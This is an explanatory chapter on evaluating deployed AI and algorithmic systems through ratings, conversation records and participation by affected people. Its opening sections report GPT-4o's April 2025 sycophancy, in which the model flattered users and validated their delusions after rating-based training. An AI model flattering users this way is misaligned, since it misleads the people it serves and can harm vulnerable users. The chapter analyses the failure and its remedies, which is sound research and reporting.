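The best-known failure of user ratings occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it sycophantic, meaning that it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear. GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published a week after the release, explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. These included better use of memory, fresher data and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

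OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also says that ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of ratings from that of the other changes.

Before release, the update generally did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of those used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving a small group of users the new version to compare it with the old one. These users seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back every day, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation syndicated in Khaleej Times.

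According to OpenAI, some expert testers who tried the model by hand thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. The Khaleej Times article describes a clearer warning. A member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the team had found the model too eager to validate users and keep them talking, and three employees said the team had set up a channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI weighed these doubts against the favourable test results and released the update because users had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

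The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon shared screenshots of absurd flattery, as *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as it should. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began to restore an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

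### What approval hid and complaints revealed

OpenAI used people's ratings to help train the model, then used ratings and preferences to help decide whether to release it. If people tend to reward flattery, a model trained on their ratings will also do well in a test that relies on the same kind of feedback. The expert testers applied a different standard, so they could notice problems that this feedback did not reveal. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

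But users also exposed the fault, within days and for free. Their screenshots showed the question, the answer and what was wrong with it, all of which a thumbs-up or thumbs-down leaves out. The screenshots also let people see flattery addressed to somebody else, which is easier to recognise than flattery of one's own ideas. Once others had posted similar examples, it was hard to dismiss any of them as a fluke.

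Public complaints are biased towards faults that look ridiculous in a screenshot, and users who believe the flattery have no reason to complain. In March 2025, before the update, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of puzzling emails about conversations with ChatGPT. According to The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), the writers said the chatbot understood them as no person ever had and was helping them solve mysteries of the universe. These emails would have counted as very positive ratings, but they were among the first signs that some users were losing touch with reality.

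The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* reports that OpenAI went back to a version from March that had sycophancy issues of its own. The complaints led OpenAI to replace the most blatantly sycophantic version with a subtler one.

OpenAI still considers ratings useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. But it is safer for developers to use ratings to choose which conversations to examine than to decide what counts as a good answer. For that, they need a standard that doesn't depend on whether the user was pleased, such as whether the facts were right or, where possible, what happened later.

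### What developers have done about sycophancy since

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle updates together with their known limitations. It said it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training, which would help with advice that people later regret, but less with bad advice that they are still pleased with months afterwards.

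OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the average score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main model. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers became 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users. These are large improvements, but the card gives no absolute rate for real users. If OpenAI used the same scoring method to train and to test, some of the gain might come from the model learning to get good scores without becoming less sycophantic.

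OpenAI also continued to learn from users' behavior with GPT-5, which included a router that chose between a fast model and a slower, more thorough one. The company trained the router on signals such as when users switched models, which answers they preferred, and measured correctness. Including correctness guards against a router that only favors answers people like, although the system card doesn't specify how much weight correctness had.

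In October 2025 OpenAI updated the model again after consulting more than 170 mental health experts. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports 65% to 80% fewer responses to distressed users that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, and introduces a test for emotional reliance. Georgetown Law (2025) replied that the announcement raised further questions for parents, policymakers and mental health professionals. The Decoder notes that OpenAI brought back a warmer tone and customisable personalities the same month. A warm tone isn't the same as flattery, but the change shows that OpenAI was still under pressure to please users.

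*ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, by Губайловский in the Russian magazine TechInsider, reports on a Stanford study of known weaknesses in language models. Almost half of the weaknesses reportedly disappeared, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three got worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Impressions of individual products vary. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* found users who thought ChatGPT flattered them as much as ever, while the reporter's own five tests suggested otherwise. The tests and complaints are too few to settle the matter.

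Anthropic has used feedback in a way that avoids rewarding approval. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude models what to do in their own lives. An automated classifier found sycophancy in 9% of the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. It was also twice as common when users pushed back against Claude's answer, at 18% compared with 9%. A user who argues until Claude gives in might well give the final answer a thumbs up.

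Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial conversations about relationships for training, and had another copy of Claude grade the answers against the company's written principles. To test the new models, it used real conversations in which older models had been sycophantic, which users had shared by pressing a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. The new model had to continue each conversation partway through, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. Pressing either button shares the conversation, so a flattering answer could become a test case whether the user liked or disliked it.

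Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it improved on other subjects too. Anthropic says it changed many things between the two models, so it can't say how much the new training contributed. The grading was automated, and staff checked only a small subset. The company also can't tell from a transcript whether someone followed Claude's advice, or who they would have asked instead, so it proposes to interview people afterwards.

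## What developers learn from records of use

All 470 physicians who used the AI scribe left records by using it, though only 55 left a comment. A chatbot's records include the text of each conversation, its date and the account it came from. They cover people who would never press a feedback button, so they avoid one of the main biases of ratings. But there are far too many conversations for staff to read, and users wouldn't want strangers to see some of them. Developers therefore have AI models read them and report what large groups of conversations have in common.

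### How Clio works

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the system that Anthropic built for this purpose. First, a small model reads each conversation and answers fixed questions about it, such as what the user asked for. Each answer is called a "facet". Ordinary code can compute simpler facets, such as the number of messages. In one public example, a user asked how to make a father in a modified version of Minecraft, and the model wrote that the user wanted help creating a father character.

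Next, an algorithm called k-means groups summaries with similar meanings, much as BERTopic grouped the doctors' comments about the AI scribe. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description. The Minecraft request ended up in a group about video game development. Clio then sorts thousands of these groups into broader ones, which analysts can explore on a map. Processing 100,000 conversations cost an estimated $49.

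To test Clio's accuracy, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics in 15 languages. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right one of 20 broad topics, compared with 5% for random guessing. It sorted 84% correctly in a second set, about harmful subjects. Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The main fault was that summaries of long conversations sometimes left out some of the user's requests.

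Clio protects privacy in four ways. The model that summarises conversations is instructed to leave out private details, and so is the model that describes the groups. Clio discards any group with too few accounts or conversations. A final model removes groups whose descriptions still contain private information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, about 10% of the conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small organisation, compared with 1.5% of the summaries and none of the group descriptions. Another AI model checked for these details, and it had scored 98% on a separate set of 1,237 examples.

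Anthropic relaxes these protections when it uses Clio to look for misuse. It can then trace results to individual accounts, and a few authorised staff may read flagged conversations. This is how it found a network of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation had broken the rules.

Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's safety classifiers, which are meant to flag harmful conversations. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with job applications and others discussing the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Conversation records are good evidence of whether these classifiers work, because the classifiers' job is to separate harmful conversations from harmless ones, and the mistakes are visible in the conversations themselves. Most systems have a purpose outside the conversation, so their records are harder to interpret.

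### From topics to success

Anthropic has since used Clio for a series of reports on AI and work. The first covered about a million conversations from one week, filtered to those about work, according to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025). In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) added measures of task complexity, skill level, purpose, autonomy and success. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Claude succeeded less often at more complex tasks, and that Anthropic roughly halved its estimate of AI's effect on productivity after analysing the failures. Counting how often people use a system can therefore greatly overstate what it achieves.

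In these reports, a model judges "success" from a transcript. In March, Anthropic (2026) found that experienced users were more likely to get successful responses, and attributed this to better habits. Part of the difference might also be because people who got poor results stopped using Claude.

Agents leave fuller records than chatbots. Anthropic studied about 400,000 sessions that about 235,000 people had with its coding agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. A session's record may show whether the code ran, but not whether customers found the finished program useful.

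Three outside groups have also used Clio, now called Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports their first results. A Stanford team found that over half of the conversations involved work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly did such work themselves. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, the user set the direction and Claude assisted. An Oxford team is studying how users' feelings relate to Claude's behaviour.

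METR is estimating how much time Claude Code saves. It has Claude guess how long each task would have taken without AI, then compares the guess with the time the task actually took. Early results suggest that newer models save more time. METR also found that Claude's guesses correlated with known completion times from an earlier study, but correlated guesses can still be far too high or too low. If Claude guessed twice the true time for every task, the correlation would be perfect, and a tool that saved no time would appear to halve the time needed.

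### OpenAI's study of ChatGPT

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025 and took one message from each. They excluded business accounts, logged-out users, users who said they were under 18, anyone who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and deleted conversations. Software removed identifying details. A model then sorted each message into fixed categories, using up to ten earlier messages as context, and no researcher read any of the messages.

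The team also linked categories of use to education and occupation for about 130,000 users. An outside partner held the employment data in a "clean room", a system that runs only approved calculations. It released no results for groups of fewer than 100 people.

In about 77% of messages, users asked for practical guidance, information or help with writing. Only 4.2% of messages were about programming. The share unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% in June 2025, but the number of work messages also grew, from 213 million a day to 716 million. Messages about relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of the sample, which would be about 50 million messages a day at the volume of June 2025.

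The study's closest measure of whether ChatGPT does what it is meant to do is "interaction quality". A model labels an exchange good, bad or unknown based on signs of satisfaction in the user's next message. By July 2025 good exchanges were more than four times as common as bad ones. The ratio was above seven for self-expression, 2.7 for technical help and 1.7 for images and other media. These differences don't establish that ChatGPT was better at emotional support than at technical help, because people may be more polite in one kind of conversation. The sample also includes the days in April 2025 when ChatGPT was flattering its users, and a user who thanked it for the flattery would have counted as satisfied.

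OpenAI now publishes regular updates under the name Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages up to September 2026 but excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex, so OpenAI says it probably understates business and technical use. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. This suggests they find it useful, though people also return to products that waste their time.

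### What the records can and can't show

Records are a good way to find uses that nobody planned. For example, a chatbot developer might notice a new group of conversations in which people paste in letters from the benefits agency and ask why their money is late. The agency may not know that its letters are unclear. A fixed list of categories could hide these conversations under "seeking information", but Clio could show them as a separate group because it forms its groups from the conversations themselves.

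A user who asks the same question four times probably hasn't had a useful answer. But the Stanford team found that friction often helps, because it leads people to clarify what they want. Training a model to minimise follow-up messages might therefore make it less useful.

Users' silence is hard to interpret. If 1,000 people ask a chatbot to draft an appeal against a benefits decision, 240 might reply with thanks, 60 might complain and 700 might leave without replying. Satisfied users outnumber dissatisfied ones by four to one among those who reply, but the share of all users who are satisfied could be anywhere from 24% to 94%. Even knowing the exact share wouldn't show how many appeals succeeded.

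*Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) describes a search for failures in 100,000 public transcripts. The researchers left out conversations that ended in an immediate refusal, because these usually began with invalid input. This makes the sample cleaner, but it would also exclude reasonable requests that the model immediately refused.

In the *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), Anthropic warns that Claude will answer a question about every conversation, even if the text gives it little to go on. If asked to identify a problem in each conversation, it will name one. If asked about users' attitudes to running, it might infer from a request for book recommendations that someone dislikes running. Claude also tends to exaggerate, for example by describing agreement with a user as "uncritical sycophancy". Anthropic therefore advises researchers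 not to use the groups to estimate how common a harm is, and says that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics. Researchers can reduce the number of unsupported answers by offering "nothing notable" as an option.

Records of use lack some information, however well a model analyses them. Rao and colleagues found that developers have a limited understanding of what users intend. One reason is that users often don't state their purpose. Someone who asks how a benefit is calculated may be a claimant, a caseworker or a student. The conversation also usually ends before the user acts on the answer. Developers can ask people later. Anthropic interviews some users with Anthropic Interviewer, and may combine their answers with aggregated summaries of their use of Claude. That could connect a conversation to its result, but only for people who agree to an interview and remember what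 happened.

Clio also discards small groups, so it would miss a rare fault even if its consequences were severe. Dai and colleagues note that a collection of all chats gives different insights from reports people submit when something goes wrong. A claimant whose payment is late because of a flag has typed nothing into the tool, so no analysis of its conversations will find her.

Most of the published research also excludes business accounts, which a hospital or benefits agency would normally use. Anthropic's reports on work do include some traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. But the public still knows much less about use by organisations that bought a system to do a particular job than about casual use, where the purpose is often vague.

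### Who can study the records

Developers decide what to study in their records and which findings to publish. Anthropic gave its three research partners unusual freedom to choose their own questions and publish results, even ones that embarrass the company. It could review their work only for accuracy, privacy, confidential information and details that might help people break its rules. But Anthropic chose partners it already knew, and its staff had the final say on which results to share. In each study, staff altered or removed groups of conversations that made up 3% to 4% of the total, mostly to avoid revealing how people had evaded safeguards.

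The partners never saw Claude conversations, so they had to test their questions on WildChat, a set of one million ChatGPT conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected it by offering free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their transcripts. WildChat has many more casual and creative uses than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading results on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld one of the Oxford team's questions entirely for this kind of reason. OpenAI also checked its classifiers on WildChat, so they may have been less accurate on ordinary ChatGPT messages than they were on WildChat.

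WildChat has other limits. Tamkin and colleagues found that it contained many requests to write prompts for an image generator. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use changes over time, relies mainly on Microsoft's private Bing Copilot records and repeats the analysis on a larger version of WildChat. That version has about 2.5 million usable conversations from 1.8 million internet addresses, or fewer than 1.4 per address, which makes it hard to follow one person. It also has huge unexplained spikes in activity, so the researchers dropped everything after August 2024. The main alternatives have similar problems. According to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), LMSYS-Chat-1M, collected from websites where people try out and compare models, has little information about users, and ShareGPT is small.

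Donated histories let researchers follow people for longer. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which shares its main title with OpenAI's study, uses complete histories from people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan who were recruited through a crowdwork website. A program removes names and contact details on the donor's own device before upload, but an account of someone's job or family can still contain clues to who they are. Other academics may apply to use part of the data if they agree not to share it or identify anyone in it.

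| Source | Whose conversations | What outside researchers see | Main weakness for studying function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Insights pilot | Claude users on consumer plans | Descriptions and sizes of groups | Nobody outside can check a group against the text |
| OpenAI Signals | ChatGPT users on individual plans | Totals and shares in set categories | OpenAI chooses the categories |
| WildChat | People who shared chats in return for free access | Full conversations | Unusual uses, and little about any one person |
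| Donated histories | Crowdworkers in four countries | Part of the data, under an agreement | Donors may differ from other users |

### Privacy and proposals for sharing

There are good reasons not to publish all records of use. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) describes a survey in which 47% of respondents had used ChatGPT for advice on health and wellness, 35% for personal finances and 27% for mental health support. Whether they found sharing conversations acceptable depended mainly on consent and anonymity. Stein and Dunlop add that government scanning of people's chats would limit political freedom.

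Even summaries carry some privacy risk. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the pilot's results, and they couldn't identify anyone. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio on invented medical conversations and found that private details could leak despite its layers of protection. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit didn't rule it out, and that only formal guarantees would be enough.

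The best-known formal guarantee of privacy is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no one person's data can noticeably change the results. Tamkin and colleagues found it hard to apply to Clio's written descriptions. It suits tables of numbers better, and OpenAI uses differential privacy techniques for Signals and also delays release. The noise makes the results less detailed, however, and can hide a problem that affects only a few people.

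Stein and Dunlop want regulators to require companies to give vetted researchers access to records of use. Researchers could also send their calculations to a company's servers and receive only the results. As a precedent, they cite Britain's Office for National Statistics, which receives anonymised payment data from credit card providers and publishes it for economic research. They also mention monitoring businesses in high-risk fields more closely than private chats as an option. A benefits agency would be a good place to start, because a regulator could learn a lot from monthly counts of flags, reviews and changed payments without reading any conversations.

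## How affected people can take part in evaluation

The benefits tool's records can't show how a delay affected a claimant, so an evaluator has to ask her. She is unlikely to come forward, because she usually doesn't know that software picked her claim for review and never sees the reason. She may also hesitate to criticise the agency that decides whether she gets money she needs for rent.

Public registers solve a small part of this problem. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) describes a Dutch municipality whose register lists 18 algorithmic systems in use and two that it has withdrawn. One of the 18, Avola, applies the written rules on welfare eligibility, and caseworkers consult it when they decide on applications. A resident can learn from the register that Avola exists, but not what result it gave for her application.

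Affected people can take part in evaluation in several ways, which give them very different amounts of information and power.

| Arrangement | Who sets the questions | What participants see | When it happens | Can they force a change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints and appeals | The person affected, within the rules on what people may appeal | Their own decision, and more if a court orders disclosure | After the decision | Often in their own case, but in the system only if a court or regulator steps in |
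| Consultation workshops | The agency or researchers | Whatever the organisers explain | At a few sessions, before or after launch | No |
| Standing boards | Mostly the agency, though a board may raise its own topics | Presentations and documents | Repeatedly | Not if the board only advises |
| Community-led testing | The community, often with researchers | Outputs or records that members can collect | Usually after launch | Only through publicity, bargaining or new laws |
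| Evidence gathered by outside groups | Journalists, charities or academics | Whatever data and documents they can obtain | Usually after launch | Only through publicity or the courts |

### Appeals as evidence

A successful appeal is good evidence that one decision was wrong, but weaker evidence about the system as a whole. Suppose 20 of the 60 claimants whose payments changed in the benefits tool's first year appeal, and ten of them win. This wouldn't show that half of the 60 changes were wrong, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The 440 people whose payments were delayed unnecessarily probably have no decision to appeal against, since the agency eventually paid them in full. Appeals records would therefore leave out the tool's most common harm. To find it, the agency would have to accept complaints about delay and record whether the tool had flagged each claim.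 Schwartz and colleagues note that many organisations lack the skills and methods to use information from redress to change a product.

Court cases can bring out information that an agency would not publish. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) lists 30 disputes over government benefits, with the challengers' access to evidence and the outcome of each. Challengers had full access in a case about Idaho's Medicaid formula, which the state had to disclose, and in one about an Arkansas care programme, which the state changed. They had no access in Indiana, where a challenge to automated welfare decisions failed, or in California, where people got mass lockouts from unemployment benefits reversed. Access also sometimes comes after the victory. Robodebt, Australia's automated debt recovery scheme, counts as full access because of a Royal Commission that reported about three years after the government had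 dropped the scheme. The list therefore doesn't prove that access to evidence wins cases, although it's easy to see how access would help.

### Interviews about a housing algorithm

For *Understanding Frontline Workers' and Unhoused Individuals' Perspectives on AI* (2023), Kuo, Jones and colleagues interviewed 21 people about an algorithm that a US county had used for over two years to allocate housing. The county has homes for fewer than half of the people who need them. It used to rank applicants with a questionnaire that asked, among other things, whether they had exchanged sex for money. Officials worried that this was slow, inaccurate and distressing. The algorithm uses government records instead. Assuming a person stays unhoused for the next 12 months, it predicts how likely they are in that time to visit an emergency room more than four times, to enter a psychiatric hospital at public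 expense, and to go to jail. The resulting score, from 1 to 10, determines which waiting lists the person joins.

Four of the participants were county field workers who ran the algorithm, five worked for non-profit services, and 12 were or had been unhoused. The researchers met each person separately, for 108 minutes on average, and paid them $60. They used eight comic strips, each about one part of the system, such as its training data or the outcomes it predicts. The last panels were blank at first, so participants could say what they would do before they saw what the county had done. The researchers also passed on anonymous comments from the other groups, which let unhoused people respond to county workers without having to meet them.

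All the participants wanted regular opportunities to give feedback after launch. Service providers said they used to discuss the old questionnaire with the county at least once a year. The county held a few sessions to introduce the algorithm, but participants knew of no follow-up. The county still asked for feedback on its housing programmes, but these sessions usually avoided anything that seemed too technical. Field workers said there was considerable doubt within the county that people without AI expertise could say anything useful about such a complex system. One field worker thought unhoused people could comment on the housing programmes but not on the algorithm. The algorithm's developers had told the field workers' supervisor not to ask "what's in the sausage", so the field workers knew little about it themselves.

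The interviews are good evidence against that doubt. Participants raised specific problems, most of which the county could check.

| What participants pointed out | How the county could check it |
|---|---|
| Some people go to the emergency room to get warm, and others stop going as their health gets worse | Have clinicians examine a sample of people whose visits rose or fell sharply |
| Free clinics and street medical teams don't keep track of people's records | Compare scores with need among the patients of one free clinic |
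| A new programme began to reach more vulnerable people, so past cases are a poor guide | Test the predictions separately for people assessed before and after it began |
| Some people with the highest score went into programmes that offered little support | Count how many still have a home a year later, by score and programme |

A formerly unhoused man and a service provider also objected to the three predicted outcomes, which they thought measured trouble and expense for public bodies better than suffering. Obermeyer and colleagues had used the records of almost 50,000 patients to find a similar fault in the algorithm that ranked patients by cost. The interviews can't establish how much the fault matters in the housing algorithm, but they show that people can spot a doubtful proxy without data once someone explains what the system predicts.

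Participants didn't all agree on whether the algorithm should consider race. A service provider thought it couldn't be fair if it ignored race, while several unhoused people, including a Black participant, preferred that it ignore race. The researchers recruited unhoused people through county workers and service providers, so they probably missed people who avoid both. Participants thought the algorithm was likely to miss those people too.

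After the study, some service providers contacted the county about the problems they had noticed. One woman decided to send the county newer medical documents, because she now understood how her score worked.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted affected people before it tried Smart Check on live welfare applications. The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find a problem in a larger share of those it did investigate. The Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, could offer advice whether or not the city asked. Staff presented the model in late 2021 and explained its data, variables and bias analysis. In the article on the Pulitzer Center's site, Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, recalls that they wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" Two more meetings didn't persuade the council, which objected to the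 model.

In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to the city's own account, published on Openresearch.amsterdam in July 2024, the council had three objections. It thought that treating characteristics such as age as signs of risk was discriminatory, that the city would be processing too much personal data to find a small number of irregular applications, and that the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without transparency or democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at about 3%. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, so it could have found more irregular applications than that, but the city still had to explain why the gain justified the intrusion.

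The city went ahead with its first bias test in May 2022, using applications from the previous year. Investigators rechecked those the model had flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that investigated Smart Check with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw, gives these results for the original model:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
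|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share it flagged among those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, and the fourth suggests the opposite. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This choice was reasonable, but it depended more on values than on technical knowledge, so the people who would bear the burden were well placed to help make it.

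To close the gap, the team changed how much weight each past case had in training. Among the cases that had been worth investigating, it gave more weight to those of people with Western nationalities and less to those of people with non-Western nationalities. It did the reverse for the other cases. The gap almost disappeared, but the model became less fair to parents, a group the city had not tested for.

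The bias reversed in the live pilot, where the model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also flagged too many people overall, probably partly because over half of its training cases had been worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed the over-flagging, but finds the new bias harder to explain.

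The city and Lighthouse Reports give conflicting accounts of the pilot. The city reported that the model seemed to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. Its account is better supported, because it published its data and code, while the city's account gives no figures. The sources also disagree about how the city compared the model with caseworkers. According to the article on the Pulitzer Center's site, a person reviewed the same applications as the model. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, and the Algorithm Register describes staff checking the applications that the model had flagged. If the model did replace the caseworkers' screening, the city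 could compare it only with their earlier record, which is weaker evidence than a test on the same applications.

In early November 2023 Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, recommended ending the project. He argued that it would inevitably risk automating unequal treatment and that the city hadn't shown it was necessary. Groot Wassink, the official in charge, stopped it later that month because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. The elected city council, which hadn't heard about Smart Check until the month the pilot was due to start, agreed with his decision in April 2024. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

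The city stopped 20 months after the Participation Council had told it to. By then there were results from live cases, and Groot Wassink had to justify them to an elected council. The Participation Council's members had also asked whether the city should be doing this at all, which no bias test could answer. They would have preferred the city to deal with the cost of living, the constant paperwork and the distrust that claimants face. The city has since abolished the Participation Council.

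Outsiders learned of the bias against parents through tests that journalists wrote and city staff ran on the real data. Lighthouse Reports had asked for the city's records in January 2023 and received the code and documents at once, but privacy law prevented the city from sharing data on individual applicants, so the journalists received only the totals from the tests. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like this. The journalists had to trust the city's staff, who couldn't fully reproduce some of their own earlier results. Even so, a claimants' council with a statistician could use the same method to answer its own questions.

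### Audits led by users

People who can see a system's output can test it without permission. In user-led auditing, someone notices a strange result and shares it, and others try to reproduce it. Dai and colleagues cite researchers who call this "everyday algorithm auditing" and found that people draw on their own backgrounds and work knowledge when they do it. During the GPT-4o episode of April 2025, for example, some users noticed that the model had become worse at quantitative tasks, and others invented absurd prompts to see how far it would go.

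Such audits are more likely to find problems that make popular posts, and they are much harder for people who never see the output. A benefits claimant sees only their own late payment and can't tell whether the tool caused it.

Organisers can make the process more systematic by giving everyone the same reporting tool. Mozilla's *YouTube Regrets* (2021) describes RegretsReporter, a browser extension that let people report YouTube videos they wished they hadn't seen. Mozilla left "regret" undefined so that participants could report harms it hadn't thought of. According to Mozilla's summary, 37,380 people volunteered between July 2020 and May 2021, but only 1,662 of them (about 4%) submitted reports, for a total of 3,362.

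YouTube's algorithm had recommended 71% of the reported videos. YouTube has said that recommendations account for about 70% of viewing time, so this is roughly what one would expect if recommended videos were no worse than the rest. It is more useful to know that volunteers were 40% more likely to report a recommended video than one they had searched for, though this could be partly because people tend to like what they choose for themselves. The rate of regrets was 60% higher in countries where English isn't the main language. This might mean that YouTube's algorithm or moderation works less well in other languages, or that different kinds of people installed the extension there.

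Research assistants judged that about 12% of the reported videos broke YouTube's rules or shouldn't have been recommended under them. The rest include harmless videos and harmful ones that the rules don't cover. YouTube later removed about 9% of the recommended videos that volunteers had reported, but it may have done so for unrelated reasons, so the project's effect on the recommendation algorithm is unclear. The project led to more research, and in September 2022 Mozilla published a report on how much control people have over what YouTube recommends.

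### Drivers who collected their own pay records

*FairFare* (Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues, 2025) describes a project in which the affected people had more say over the question being asked. A union of ride-hail drivers in Colorado had failed to get a transparency bill passed in 2023. Some organisers thought legislators had trusted the companies' lobbyists more because the lobbyists could cite internal data. The companies could also dismiss drivers' screenshots and stories as isolated examples.

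The union was interested in fairness, and its members first suggested studying misleading bonus offers. But an offer disappears after 15 to 30 seconds, so drivers would have had to take screenshots while driving. In July 2023 an organiser instead proposed measuring the "take rate", the share of the fare that the company keeps. If a passenger pays $30 and the driver gets $18, the take rate is 40%. Several drivers had already compared figures with passengers who were angry about the price. The researchers then built a tool that gathers drivers' past trip and pay records, and 45 drivers contributed more than 76,000 trips over 18 months.

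The data cover about 1,700 trips per driver, so they describe these drivers' work in great detail but may not represent drivers elsewhere. This matters less than it would in an opinion survey, because the tool collects payment records rather than drivers' impressions. The take rate is also only one aspect of fairness, since a driver could receive a larger share and still earn less if fares fell.

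Organisers said FairFare influenced the wording and passage of Colorado's Senate Bill 24-75, which calls for ride-hail companies to disclose more data. They were closely involved in the project and had reason to value it, and many things affect whether a bill passes. But their account is plausible because they had identified a lack of data as a weakness the year before. Other groups have found data harder to get. In London, the Worker Info Exchange tried to combine records that drivers are entitled to request under data protection law, but the companies didn't fully comply.

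### Objections to participation

Volunteers don't represent everyone a system affects. This matters more for measuring how common a problem is than for discovering it. The benefits agency could avoid relying on volunteers, because it has a list of everyone the tool flagged. It could invite a random sample of 60 of the 440 people it delayed unnecessarily. At the rates in the housing study, this would cost $3,600 in payments and take 108 hours of interviews. Some people would decline, and the sample would leave out anyone who had given up on their claim, so the agency would need to look for them separately.

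Participation can also be a burden. Calacci and colleagues note the concern that research projects leave community groups to produce and maintain data. Payment helps, as do tools that collect existing records automatically. But members of Amsterdam's Participation Council withdrew after six months on Smart Check, and people in their position may reasonably decide they have better uses for their time.

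Affected people seem to be held back less by limited technical knowledge than by limited access to data. Participants in the housing study could criticise an algorithm after less than two hours of explanation. But discovering that Smart Check's bias had reversed required outcome data that only the city had.

It is harder to answer the objection that people are often consulted without being given any power. OpenAI's withdrawal of the GPT-4o update is one of the recent changes most clearly linked to public feedback, but that feedback came from users who could see the fault and embarrass the company. Benefit claimants rarely have such influence. Jauhar, Phalnikar and colleagues (2024), in *Participatory Approaches in AI Development and Governance*, point to a much stronger form of participation in Indian land law, which requires 80% of affected families to consent when the state acquires land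 for a private company to use for a public purpose.

A similar rule would be hard to apply to a benefits tool. Claimants come and go, whereas the families on a piece of land are a known group, and those who would gain from faster payments may not know they have a stake. A veto could also preserve a worse system. Amsterdam's caseworkers, for example, had biases of their own.

The agency could instead agree with claimants, before launch, on which results would oblige it to stop using the tool. For example, it could promise to switch the tool off if needless delays exceeded 210 in a year, the annual number before it had any tool. Claimants would need to see the number of needless delays to enforce this promise, but they wouldn't need to prove anything about how the algorithm works.

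## Combining individual reports into evidence about a system

One late payment proves little about the benefits tool, but an organisation that receives reports from many claimants can look for a pattern and test whether it is more than chance.

### Reports, aggregation and action

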